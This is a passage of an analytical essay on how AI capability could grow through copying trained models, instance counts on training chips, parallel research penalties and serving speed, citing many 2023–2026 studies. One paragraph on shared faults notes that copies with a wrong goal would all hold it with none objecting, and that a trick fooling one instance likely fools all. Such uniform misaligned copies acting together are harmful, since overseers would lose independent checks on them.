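Some made-up but fairly generous numbers show how these losses multiply. Suppose a clinic makes 100 edits, each of which would have added 0.4 IQ points if present from conception, or 40 in total. If each edit reaches a fifth of the relevant cells and the benefit shrinks in proportion, 8 points remain. If only half the variants still matter in adults, the gain is 4 points. If the clinic has also picked the causal variant only one time in five, the gain is less than 1 point. Better delivery and better genetic data could raise all of these fractions, so the method may eventually work. If it does, and repeated treatments are safe, the results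 of each round would help researchers choose the next set of edits. Of the biological methods for adults, this one could probably compound the most, but nobody has yet used it to make a healthy person cleverer.

### AI tools

Anyone with a phone can get help from AI without surgery or drugs. In a 2023 experiment by the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang, professionals who used ChatGPT for short writing tasks took about 40 percent less time, and graders rated their work higher. The tools have improved so much since then that those figures are probably a poor guide to what people can do with AI now.

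The ability a person gains from using AI is mostly in the tool, though it makes sense to call this enhancement if what matters is how much the person gets done. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use a standard GPT-4 chatbot while practising mathematics did 48 percent better on the practice problems than those without it. On a later exam without the chatbot, they did 17 percent worse than students who had never had it. A version designed to give hints largely avoided this harm, so using AI doesn't have to make people worse at thinking for themselves, but the large gain lasted only while students had the tool.

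This is also why AI tools can improve a person's output so quickly. When a developer releases a better model, millions of people can do more the next day, though their brains haven't changed. The gains compound, because AI researchers use the tools to build better ones.

The progress in AI that makes people more productive also improves machines that work without them, which weakens the hope that people will keep pace. Suppose an AI working alone can do 100 units of research in a month, and a human partner raises that to 120. If a later AI can do 1,000 units alone and the partner still adds 20, the pair is more than eight times as productive, but the human share has fallen from a sixth to about a fiftieth. To keep pace, the person's own contribution would have to grow as fast as the machine's.

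In 2005, two amateurs with ordinary computers won an online chess tournament against teams that included grandmasters, largely because they were good at judging which program to trust and when. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little, and overruling the program is usually a mistake.

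## Copying a trained model

Schooling, drugs and implants improve only the person who receives them, so the work has to be repeated for each person. A trained model is a file, so a developer that has trained one good model can make thousands of equally good copies within hours.

### What a copy contains

A copy of a model is another instance that runs the same weights with the same program. The operator can also copy the original's memory state, so that the new instance starts with everything the original had learned while working. For a language model, this state is the text it has read and written so far, plus numbers that the chips computed from that text and stored to avoid recomputing them. An instance that uses a computer also has files and open programs, which the operator can copy too.

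The Chinese company DeepSeek already saves and restores memory states during training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a system that logs every token as an instance writes it. When a more urgent job needs the chips, the system pauses the instance, saves its memory state and later continues from the same token. If a chip fails and the state disappears, the model can rebuild it by rereading the log.

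Two full copies are identical only at first. Models normally choose each token partly at random, and the copies may get different instructions, so they soon have different memories.

A human clone would be a copy in a much weaker sense. It would have the same genes as the original, like an identical twin, but none of the learning. A clone of a forty-year-old physicist would start as a baby who knew no physics and might not become a physicist. Genes are more like a training recipe than like weights, because producing a second adult from the same genes requires repeating the whole upbringing.

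Raising a person is slow and expensive. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, writes that a person can do productive work only after nine months of pregnancy and another two or three decades, and that the first 18 years cost $216,000 to $252,000 in the United States. By contrast, Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that an operator who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a finished copy of the newest version. The largest DeepSeek-V4 model has 1.6 trillion weights, most stored in half a byte each, so the file is roughly 800 gigabytes. A ten-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about eleven minutes.

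### What copying makes possible

Most importantly, copying lets a developer pay for a skill once and use it many times. If training costs $500 million and the developer runs 100,000 instances, the training comes to $5,000 per instance. A country that wants 100,000 more doctors has to put 100,000 people through medical school.

This makes very expensive training worthwhile. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* uses a simple model in which total output is proportional to *I* × *T*ᶜ, where *I* is the computing power spent on running instances, *T* is the computing power spent on training, and *c* is probably around 1. If *c* is 1, a company with twice as many chips gets four times the output, because it can run twice as many instances and train each of them twice as much. The result assumes that twice as many instances do twice as much work, which is often too generous, and that extra training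 can keep making up for less computing at the time of use, which holds only over a limited range.

Operators can also keep backups. If an instance makes a serious mistake on the third day of a project, they can restore its saved state from the second day.

An operator can start many instances from the same saved state. Suppose an instance spends an hour reading a large program that has a bug. The operator could save its state, start fifty instances from it, have each try a different repair, and keep the one that works. Fifty human engineers would each have to read the program first.

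Developers can then combine what separate instances learn into a single model. Genewein and colleagues note that instances with the same design can share the raw learning signal, for example by averaging the weight changes computed from each one's experience. DeepSeek instead trained more than ten expert models, in fields such as mathematics and programming, and then trained one model to imitate whichever expert was relevant to the task. A mathematician and a programmer can teach each other, but nobody can merge them into one person who is good at both. Merging models still takes more training, and Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of another agent's decisions may not contain enough information to learn how to make good ones.

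### Two lists of digital advantages

Sotala listed copying among the advantages that digital minds might have over people, and Genewein and colleagues did the same fourteen years later.

| Kind of advantage | Sotala | Genewein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Faster step-by-step processing | Faster input and output; faster internal processing |
| Capacity | More parallel processing and memory | Larger working memory; more memorised knowledge |
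| Copying | Copyability | Lossless replication; ability to move to another computer |
| Sharing | Better communication; transfer of skills | Sharing of learning experiences at high bandwidth |
| Redesign | Better algorithms; new mental modules; adjustable motivation | |
| Co-operation | Perfect co-operation between copies | |
| Freedom from human weaknesses | Fewer biases from limited computation, from assuming that other minds are human, and from social motives | |

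The second list is shorter because Genewein and colleagues included only advantages that grow with more computing power. They also mention possible disadvantages. Brains may be more energy-efficient, and people communicate slowly, which may force them to form deeper concepts than a machine with a fast connection would need.

According to Sotala, copying requires enough hardware, while nearly all the advantages other than speed and copying require minds that are easy to modify. If intelligence were a collection of special tricks that nobody could understand, redesigning a mind might be slow and difficult, but copying it would be no harder, because a technician can copy a file without knowing what any of the weights do. So even if humans and machines had equal insight, machines would still have this advantage.

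### How many instances the training chips can run

Copying a trained model's file takes few resources, but each copy needs chips to run on. A developer that has just finished training a model already has plenty, because it can run the model on the chips it used for training. Let *N* be the number of weights the model uses for each token, and *D* the number of tokens it trains on.

1. To process one token, the chips do about one multiplication and one addition per weight, so running the model takes about 2*N* operations per token.
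2. In training, they also have to work out how to change each weight, which takes about twice as much again. That makes 6*N* operations per token, or 6*ND* for the whole run.
3. The same amount of computation could therefore process 6*ND* / 2*N* = 3*D* tokens when running the model.
4. If *D* is 2 × 10¹³ (20 trillion), that is 60 trillion tokens. Over a 90-day run, it comes to about 7.7 million tokens a second.
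5. If each instance writes 50 tokens a second, the chips can run about 154,000 instances at once.

The size of the model doesn't affect how many copies the developer can run on the chips used to train it. A model ten times larger takes ten times as much computation to run, but the developer also needed ten times as many chips to train it in 90 days.

The assumed values are realistic. DeepSeek trained its largest V4 model on 33 trillion tokens, which would raise the estimate to about 255,000 instances. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, another Chinese model, writes 32.9 tokens a second. At that speed, the original 20 trillion tokens would give about 235,000 instances, each working more slowly.

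However, chips are less efficient at writing text than at training. During training the whole text is already there, so a chip can process thousands of tokens at once. An instance that is writing has to finish one token before it starts the next, and the chip spends much of its time fetching weights from memory. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that each eight-chip machine could read 52,300 tokens a second but write only 22,300.

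Operators reduce the waste by having each chip serve many instances together, but this slows down every instance. *Inference economics of language models* (2025) models this trade-off between speed and cost. In tests reported in SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200*, a chip could process up to 2,965 tokens a second, counting both reading and writing. When each user had to get 50 tokens a second, the total fell to 982.

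DeepSeek's figures allow a rough check on the formula. On one day in February 2025, its service wrote 168 billion tokens at an average of 20 to 22 a second for each request, according to Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, so about 93,000 instances were writing at any moment. At the speeds DeepSeek gives for each machine, reading and writing together would have needed about 1,800 chips. DeepSeek had trained the underlying model, V3, on 14.8 trillion tokens in about 54 days, using 2,048 chips of the same type. The formula predicts that 1,800 of those chips could run about 400,000 instances at that speed, more than four times the actual number. Part of the gap is because the formula leaves out the work of reading users' requests.

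If the same shortfall applied to the 154,000 instances above, about 35,000 would remain. The true figure might be even lower, because 50 tokens a second is more than twice the speed of DeepSeek's service.

Long texts further reduce the number of instances that fit on a chip, because each instance's memory state grows with every token. DeepSeek's service was keeping about 5,000 tokens in memory for each one it wrote, whereas an instance working for days on a large program might need hundreds of thousands. Better engineering can greatly reduce the memory needed. With a million tokens in memory, the largest V4 model needs a tenth of the space that an earlier DeepSeek model needed.

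Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and the training algorithm rewards good answers, also complicates the calculation because it can take a great deal of computation that *D* does not include. The developer can run extra instances afterwards if it bought more chips for this stage, but not if it used the same chips for longer.

Models that reason at length need more tokens for each task. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of a model that needs 100 times as much computing per task, so the same chips can handle only 1 percent as many tasks at once.

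### Why published estimates differ

The Forethought essay also cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the chips used to train a leading model could run "millions" of copies. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* quotes the writer Holden Karnofsky's suggestion of several hundred million copies, each running for about a year. The post argues that the first human-level systems may be much more expensive to run than Karnofsky assumed.

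Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimates how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match in output, on tasks that GPT-5 could do. The median estimate is 7 million, with a 90 percent range from 400,000 to about 300 million. The range is so wide largely because nobody knows how many tokens equal a day of human work. A person who thinks at 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in eight hours. But GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person one hour, so by that measure an eight-hour day equals 800,000 to 8 million tokens.

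An instance that writes 50 tokens a second around the clock produces 4.3 million tokens a day. 154,000 instances would match about 2.8 million workers on the measure based on thinking speed, and between 83,000 and 830,000 on the measure based on software tasks.

| Source | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation above | 154,000 | Instances on the training chips, in theory |
| Same, with DeepSeek's shortfall | 35,000 | Instances on the training chips, in practice |
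| Amodei | Millions | Copies on the training chips |
| Karnofsky | Several hundred million | Copies of the first human-level AI, for a year each |
| Epoch AI | 7 million | Human-equivalent workers on the chips OpenAI uses to run models |

Even the lowest figure is large for a research workforce. Epoch AI puts the total staff of the leading AI laboratories at around 10,000, and many of them are not researchers. (The instances would not all be as good as a researcher, of course, and some of the chips would be busy with customers or experiments.)

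### How quickly the number grows

The number of instances would increase even if nobody trained a better model. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from more efficient algorithms. They find that over the past decade, the computing power a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, spending on hardware by about 2.5, and the efficiency of algorithms by about 3. The product is 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year.

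If all of that growth went into running the same model, 154,000 instances would become 1.5 million after one year and 154 million after three. After five years there would be 15 billion, more than the number of people alive.

Developers are unlikely to use all their extra computing power to run more copies of the same model, because they also want better models. Suppose a developer gets ten times as much computing power and trains a new model with about 3.2 times as many weights (*N*) on about 3.2 times as many tokens (*D*). In the formula, the number of instances depends on *D* and not on *N*, so the training chips can run only about 3.2 times as many instances of the new model, though each should be more capable.

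Genewein and colleagues say that each of their growth rates is uncertain and that errors in them multiply. Algorithms may be improving sixfold a year, which would bring total growth to more than twentyfold, but spending on hardware may not keep growing so fast. Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed piece of work to fall about fourfold a year, so work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. AI 2027's bolder *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million copies of a superintelligent AI at 50 times human thinking speed, using only 6 percent of its computing power.

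### Copying a mind that nobody can improve

The effects of copying language models are hard to separate from those of other progress, because developers copy and improve the models at the same time. Robin Hanson imagined a clearer case in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). An upload is a working model of a particular person's brain, running on a computer. To make one, engineers would need to know how each small part of a brain, such as a cell or a synapse, behaves, and to record how all the parts of that person's brain connect. They would not need to understand how the whole produces thought. Hanson compares this to moving a program to a new type of computer without understanding the program.

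Nobody has uploaded a human mind, but the idea is a good test of the parity claim. An upload would be no cleverer than the original person and would understand its own brain no better. If self-improvement depended only on insight, uploading would not make it any easier.

Yet the upload would have every advantage that comes from copying. In Hanson's example, a copy of a contract lawyer could start work immediately, without a childhood or law school. If the lawyer kept agreeing to new copies for as long as they could earn a living, they could soon make up a large share of all contract lawyers, and wages would fall until no more copies were made. The number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could build hardware for them. Sotala cites Shulman's suggestion that an operator could save an upload while it was rested and eager to work, then go back to that version whenever it got tired.

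Hanson's lawyers would do far more legal work than one person could, but none would have a better legal mind than the original. If she could not solve a problem even with unlimited time, adding more copies of her would not solve it.

Someone who thinks an advanced AI would find itself as hard to improve as people find their own brains can reasonably concede that machines can be copied and people can't, and that this difference probably won't disappear as machines become more complicated. But copying looks more like rapid population growth than self-improvement. The machines' total ability could rise sharply without any single machine getting smarter, provided there were plenty of spare chips and the copies' work combined well.

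This is a large concession. The human population grew fastest in the 1960s, at about 2 percent a year, a rate that would double it in 35 years. Tenfold growth a year means doubling every 3.6 months.

The sceptic is still right that adding instances does not automatically compound. A second thousand instances needs as many chips as the first thousand. For copying to lead to an intelligence explosion, the instances would have to design better models or chips, or at least speed up the search for them by testing many changes at once.

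### Chips and shared faults

A developer can copy a model in minutes, but building a data centre to run the copies may take years. Demand for computing power has already exceeded supply at times. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* describes how AI companies raised prices and limited access to their models. DeepSeek's engineers had to leave gaps in a table comparing V4 with its rivals because two competing services were "too busy" to answer their test questions. A company also has to divide its chips between running copies of its current model and training a better one.

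Copies also share the original's faults. Suppose three human reviewers each have a 10 percent chance of missing an error in a proof, for unrelated reasons. All three will miss it one time in a thousand. If three copies of one model each have the same 10 percent chance, but because of the same gap in their training, all three will miss it 10 percent of the time, and adding a thousand more copies won't help. Hanson expected that a large family of uploads would suffer from "reduced diversity of thought" and do worse in creative jobs, though he thought standardised workers might find it easier to build a reputation.

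The same uniformity makes co-operation easier and riskier. Sotala suggests that identical minds with the same goals could work together without cheating one another, provided that each cared about the shared goal and not about its own survival. But if the goal were wrong, every copy would have it, and none would have a reason to object. A trick that fools one instance is also likely to fool the rest, and anyone who steals the weights also gets the model's skills.

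Operators can reduce these problems by giving instances different instructions, or by having models from different developers check one another's work. Such checks help less when the models have learned from much the same text. Using different models also loses some of the benefits of copying, since their instances cannot continue from the same memory state or average their weight changes.

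## How much more many copies get done

A developer that runs 154,000 instances will not make progress 154,000 times as fast as it would with one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) explains why by comparing research with production. A factory owner who doubles the workers, machines and land can make at least twice as many goods by repeating the same process. But if two research teams produce the same algorithm, the second copy is worth almost nothing. More researchers speed up progress only if they can do different useful things at the same time and then combine the results.

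### Steps that have to wait

Trammell gives the example of trying to make a robot factory more productive. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because somebody has to think of a change, make it and test it, probably several times, and each round has to wait for the one before.

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, gives the limit. If a share *s* of the work has to happen one step at a time, and *n* workers can split the rest perfectly, the work goes faster by a factor of

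1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*n*).

Suppose a project would take one researcher 100 days, and 10 of those days go to steps that researchers can't divide among themselves. Ten researchers would finish in 19 days, about five times as fast as one. With 154,000 researchers, the other 90 days of work would shrink to less than a minute, but the project would still take 10 days. Adding more researchers could never make it more than ten times as fast. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) describes this limit as a hard upper bound on the speedup from parallel work.

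The bound holds only for a particular way of working. With a good enough simulator of the robot factory, engineers could test many changes at once and spend less time waiting.

Splitting the work can also add waiting. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), three AI agents (instances that work through a task step by step, often with tools) planned three routes at the same time. They then had to find and fix the conflicts between their routes, so they needed at least three rounds before they could accept all three. A single agent improving one route at a time could be ahead at first.

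### The parallel penalty

Economists who study research usually use a different rule. If *n* researchers work at once, they make *n* to the power λ (lambda) times as much progress as one, where λ is normally between 0 and 1. The shortfall from *n* times as much progress is called the parallel penalty. If λ is 1 there is no penalty, and if λ is 0 the extra researchers add nothing. If λ is 0.5, four researchers get twice as much done as one, and 154,000 instances get about 390 times as much done as one.

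| λ | Gain from doubling the researchers | Progress of 154,000 compared with 1 | Progress of 154,000 compared with 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 11 times | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 41% | 390 times | 12 times |
| 0.6 | 52% | 1,300 times | 21 times |
| 0.8 | 74% | 14,000 times | 56 times |
| 1 | 100% | 154,000 times | 154 times |

The instances count as 390 researchers who never get in one another's way. Human researchers in a real laboratory do get in one another's way, and at a λ of 0.5 a thousand of them count as only 32. So if each instance is as good as one human researcher, the instances make about 12 times as much progress as the laboratory, as the last column shows.

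Unlike Amdahl's law, this rule sets no upper limit on the gain from adding researchers. Trammell thinks that is unrealistic, because it implies that enough engineers could double the robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. A λ that fits small changes in the number of researchers may therefore be too high for very large ones.

### Estimates from human research

Most estimates of λ come from an equation by the economist Charles Jones:

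growth rate of technology = θ × *A*^(−β) × *I*^λ

Here *A* is the level of technology, *I* is the amount of research going on, and θ is a constant. β measures how much harder new ideas get to find as technology advances. This is separate from the parallel penalty, because someone working alone can run out of easy ideas, and a crowd can duplicate work while easy ideas are still plentiful. But if the number of researchers grows for decades and progress stays steady, it is hard to tell how much each effect held progress back.

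Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, call the duplication "stepping on toes". Two people may independently discover the same improvement in inkjet printing, or several firms may knowingly race for one patent. Jones and Williams estimated a minimum for λ from how much research pays. In their model,

λ = (return on research × share of output spent on research) / productivity growth.

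They chose deliberately low figures for the return (30 percent) and the share of output (2.2 percent), and productivity had grown by 1.25 percent a year. That gives 0.3 × 0.022 / 0.0125, or about 0.5. If there had been much more duplication than this, the return on extra research would have been lower than economists have found.

Other estimates are lower. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, combined published results and found an average of about 0.2, though studies that measured research by labour tended to give higher values. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.85. For AI research, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) uses 0.6. A λ of 0.2 is hard to believe for a well-run laboratory, since it would mean 1,000 researchers get only four times as much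 done as one.

The range is wide because the data are poor. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) report in *Estimating Idea Production* that researchers often can't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean the amount of research makes no difference. One difficulty is deciding whom to count. For a chess program, that could be the people working on the leading programs or everyone who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the first group can grow much faster than the second. Spending is a poor measure too, because a surge in spending partly goes into higher wages, and new recruits may be less able than existing researchers. Both effects make λ look lower than it is.

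### Experiments with teams of agents

With AI agents, an experimenter can choose the size of the team and give every team the same task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams of up to four, in 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. In some teams the agents never communicated, in others they debated, and in others a lead agent divided up the work and checked it. The percentages below compare the average scores of the best and worst team structures with that of a single agent.

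| Task | One agent's score | Best team structure | Worst team structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

Financial analysis splits up naturally. One agent could read a company's filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the effects on its operations. Crafting doesn't split up this way, and a single agent could make a stone wall in three steps, by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting the wall. A team gave one agent the job of researching the recipe and another the job of checking an inventory that everyone could already see, which left one agent doing the only necessary work.

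Across all the tasks and structures, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents on average. Adding agents tended to hurt performance when a single agent could score above about 45 percent. Teams also used more tokens than single agents, from 58 percent more for teams that didn't communicate to about six times as many for the most elaborate structure.

Kim and colleagues' test was hard for teams because it gave a team and a single agent the same total number of steps. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) made a similar comparison with questions that require several linked facts. With equal numbers of thinking tokens, one agent usually did as well as a team or better, which suggests that many of the gains reported for teams came from extra computing. That is a good reason not to split a fixed amount of computing among many agents, but it matters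 less to a developer who has many spare chips and wants to know what extra computing can do.

The harm from poor coordination is clearer in programming. In *CooperBench* (2026), two agents each added a feature to the same program. For example, one changed how the program saved images while the other added backups to the same process. Agents based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 25 percent of the time, around 50 percent less often than one agent doing both jobs.

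Those models are now old, but the problem remained in November 2026. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) found that success still fell sharply when agents worked on shared code in parallel, even if they could check their work against the correct tests. Letting them take repeated turns cost 1.7 to 2 times as much as using one agent for the whole job, and the combined result was right only 52 to 70 percent of the time. If hundreds of agents took turns, most would spend their time waiting.

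Results on research problems are more encouraging, though uneven. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), ten agents proposed changes to a training recipe and tested each one in a ten-minute run. They ran 7.4 to 8 times as many trials as one agent, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.9. But this counts trials, not progress, and ten agents can easily test the same idea.

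*Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) measured progress itself. Four agents did better than one on three tasks out of four, with a 21 percent higher score on a programming-contest problem. On the fourth task, improving the training of a small language model called nanochat, they brought no gain at all. This is the result most relevant to machines improving machines, and it is a discouraging one, although it is a single task with a small team. In *ENPIRE* (2026), where each agent had its own robot to experiment with, adding more pairs sharply cut the time needed to find a reliable way of controlling the robots. The agents copied and merged one another's successful training recipes without human help. (*AIRA_2* (2026) tried one to eight agents on AI research for 72 hours, but fitted the results to a formula that already assumed diminishing returns, so the fit is no evidence that returns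 diminish.)

Some much larger projects have also worked. Genewein and colleagues mention one in which AI translated Bun, a 500,000-line program, from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 copies of the company's model Claude wrote a compiler, a program that turns code into instructions a processor can run. The copies worked well in parallel until they tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, where they all hit the same bug, fixed it separately and overwrote one another's changes. Carlini got around this by having an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each copy had different bugs to fix.

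Trammell calls such tools and methods "parallelization technology". They suggest that λ depends partly on how well the work is organised, and that it can improve.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Good organisation doesn't help much if every copy has the same wrong belief. Suppose an operator asks *n* instances how much a change to a training recipe will help, and averages their answers. If the errors of any two instances have a correlation of ρ, the average is as accurate as one from

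*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent advisers. With a ρ of 0.2, ten instances count as 3.6 advisers and 154,000 count as 5. However many more the operator adds, they will never count as more than 1/ρ. This limit applies to judging and checking, and is no obstacle when the instances are all doing different jobs.

Mixing models from different developers helps less than one might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time on one set of questions. The overlap was greater for models from the same developer and, more worryingly, for more accurate models. The study compared different models, so copies of a single model would probably overlap even more.

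*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used teams made from a single model. Teams of small models did worse than one agent. With larger models, accuracy on reasoning problems rose to a peak and then fell sharply as the team grew, but it fell less on questions that mainly required knowledge. The larger models dated from 2024, and current ones might do better.

Sharing results can reduce variety further, because everyone may follow the first promising idea. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) had agents speed up small programs that run on AI chips. Agents that shared their experience and had specialised roles wrote programs that took 1.9 to 27.5 percent less time than those of agents working independently, and up to 33.9 percent less than those of agents that shared experience but had no special roles. So in at least one case, agents that shared without roles must have written slower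 programs than agents working independently.

### Whether human penalties apply to copies

Parts of the human penalty should be smaller for copies. The thousandth copy is as able as the first and doesn't require a higher salary. Copies owned by one developer have no reason to race one another for a patent, although rival developers will still duplicate each other's work.

New copies are also less of a burden than new staff. The software engineer Fred Brooks observed in 1975 that adding people to a late software project makes it later, partly because existing staff have to stop and train them. An operator can start a new instance with everything an experienced one has already read. Operators can also wipe an instance's memory when it gets stuck, whereas a human team can't forget its failed ideas so easily. In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting*, agents that communicated and periodically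 started afresh finished 15 percent ahead of ordinary parallel agents on one problem.

Lack of variety is a reason to expect less from many copies. Trammell says quantum mechanics might have progressed more slowly with a hundred Einsteins than with one Einstein and one Bohr. Trammell thinks further training could eventually make groups of instances more varied than human teams, but today they are much less varied.

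The human estimates are also a weak guide to such large and sudden increases. According to Jones and Williams, American industry's research spending grew 3.5 percent a year between 1957 and 1997. Nobody has seen what happens when one field goes from a thousand researchers to 154,000 within months, and the controlled experiments on agents have mostly used teams of ten or fewer. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work.

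Trammell expects automation to bring a large one-time jump in how many researchers can usefully work together, and expects that limit to rise afterward only as parallelization technology improves. If the limit rises as fast as research effort, it doesn't slow an intelligence explosion. If it rises somewhat more slowly, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it rises more slowly still, progress may be faster than today without continuing to accelerate.

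Suppose, though, that the human penalty applies in full to copies, with a λ of 0.5. Research effort that grows by 3.5 percent a year then speeds up progress by 1.7 percent a year, before allowing for ideas getting harder to find. If the number of instances grew tenfold a year, progress would become 3.2 times as fast each year. Even with a λ of 0.2, it would get 58 percent faster each year. But tenfold growth in instances would use up all the developer's extra effective compute, leaving none for the instances' experiments.

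## Processor speed and thinking speed

When every step in a task depends on the one before, running more copies of a model won't finish the task sooner, but raising the model's serial speed will. Doing that doesn't require anyone to understand how the model thinks.

People who expect machines to think very fast often start by comparing hardware. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom puts the peak rate of a neuron at about 200 signals a second (200 hertz) and that of a microprocessor at about 2 billion ticks a second (2 gigahertz), which is ten million times faster. If thought sped up by the same factor, a machine could do a year's thinking in about three seconds.

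### What happens in one tick

A tick is not a unit of thought, as Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, points out. Ege Erdil works through the example of the A100, an Nvidia chip that ticks 1.41 billion times a second. A neural network spends most of its time on matrix multiplications, which combine a layer's inputs with its weights. The A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication at all, and about 100 microseconds for one big enough to use the chip efficiently. A language model might have 100 layers with two multiplications in each, and they have to happen in order:

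200 × 100 microseconds = 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens a second.

The chip's clock ticks about 28 million times in those 20 milliseconds. It ticks about seven million times as fast as a neuron fires, but the model writes tokens at only a quarter of the neuron's firing rate.

Erdil also compared total computation. By a common estimate, the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, about as many as Nvidia's H100 chip, but it uses 20 watts and the chip uses 700. That much computation would be enough to run the language models of the time at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which those models thought faster than people.

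Several readers disagreed. One, an engineer who works on AI chips, accepted the calculation but attributed the slowness to shared arithmetic units. An ordinary chip uses the same units for one layer after another, whereas the brain has separate wiring for every connection. The engineer estimated that hardware with its own arithmetic unit for every weight could run one or two million times as fast as a brain. For a model with 175 billion weights, it would take about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100. Erdil replied that such a chip could be so large that the speed of light would limit its clock speed. The engineer would have used thousands of small chips with optical links, but agreed that nobody was likely to build such a machine, because slower, shared hardware earns more money from the same amount of silicon.

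Another reader pointed out that a single firing of a neuron isn't a thought either. This is fair, but it makes the ratio of ten million even less useful.

One claim is that whenever AI can do a task at all, it does it far faster than people. Erdil's counterexample is chess in 1997, when a program on a home computer needed orders of magnitude more thinking time than the top humans to play as well as they did. Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to play about as well as Kasparov at normal speed.

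Erdil is right about clock speed, but the conclusion about thinking speed was too strong even at the time. Erdil estimates that a person types perhaps one word a second and a model writes about twenty. The limit of 50 tokens a second also applies only if the operator wants to use the chip efficiently. With the minimum of 4.5 microseconds per multiplication, the same calculation gives about 1,100 tokens a second. Gizchina's *Xiaomi MiMo-V2.5-Pro Just Hit 1,000 Tokens Per Second!* (2026) reports that Xiaomi and a partner passed 1,000 tokens a second in June, using a standard eight-chip server and a model with a trillion weights.

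### Bits, tokens and finished tasks

In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, neuroscientists at Caltech, tried to measure the speed of human thought by calculating how much information people's behaviour contains. A fast typist produces about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded gives a similar figure. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, so memorising one means taking in 65 bits, which a champion did in about 5.5 seconds. The senses, by contrast, deliver roughly a billion bits a second.

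By the same rule, a token of about four characters carries about 4 bits, so a model that writes 50 tokens a second would produce 200 bits a second, 20 times as much as the typist.

The human figure may well be too low. Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski replied in *The brain works at more than 10 bits per second* (2025) that it leaves out the fast, mostly unconscious control of the body, such as keeping one's balance. It also measures only output, so if a chess player considers twenty moves and rejects nineteen, it counts only the move played. And a count of bits can't distinguish a wise sentence from a foolish one of the same length, which is equally a problem when measuring machines.

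The time to finish a task is a better measure for anyone who wants work done. GPT-5 typically needed 100,000 to a million tokens for a software task that takes a person an hour. If one instance writes all of them at 50 tokens a second, it needs between 33 minutes and five and a half hours. So a model can write twenty times as fast as a person and still finish later, because it writes so many more words.

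### How fast models ran in 2026

On 13 August 2026, OpenAI announced a faster way to run GPT-5.6 Sol, then its best model. *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) gives the speed as up to 750 tokens a second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. The standard speed must have been about 54 tokens a second. At 750 tokens a second, the software task above would take between 2 and 22 minutes.

OpenAI got this speed by running the model on chips from Cerebras, which reported no loss of quality. This did not require a better way of thinking. Biologists can't move a person's mind into a faster brain, so machines have an advantage here even if both kinds of mind are equally hard to understand.

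The gain on whole tasks was smaller. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) reports Cerebras's own results on GDPval, a set of tasks from professional jobs, which Ultrafast finished 5.6 times as fast as the standard service. OpenAI's announcement gives no figure for whole tasks. Cerebras has a commercial interest in reporting a high figure, though it could have advertised only the figure of 14.

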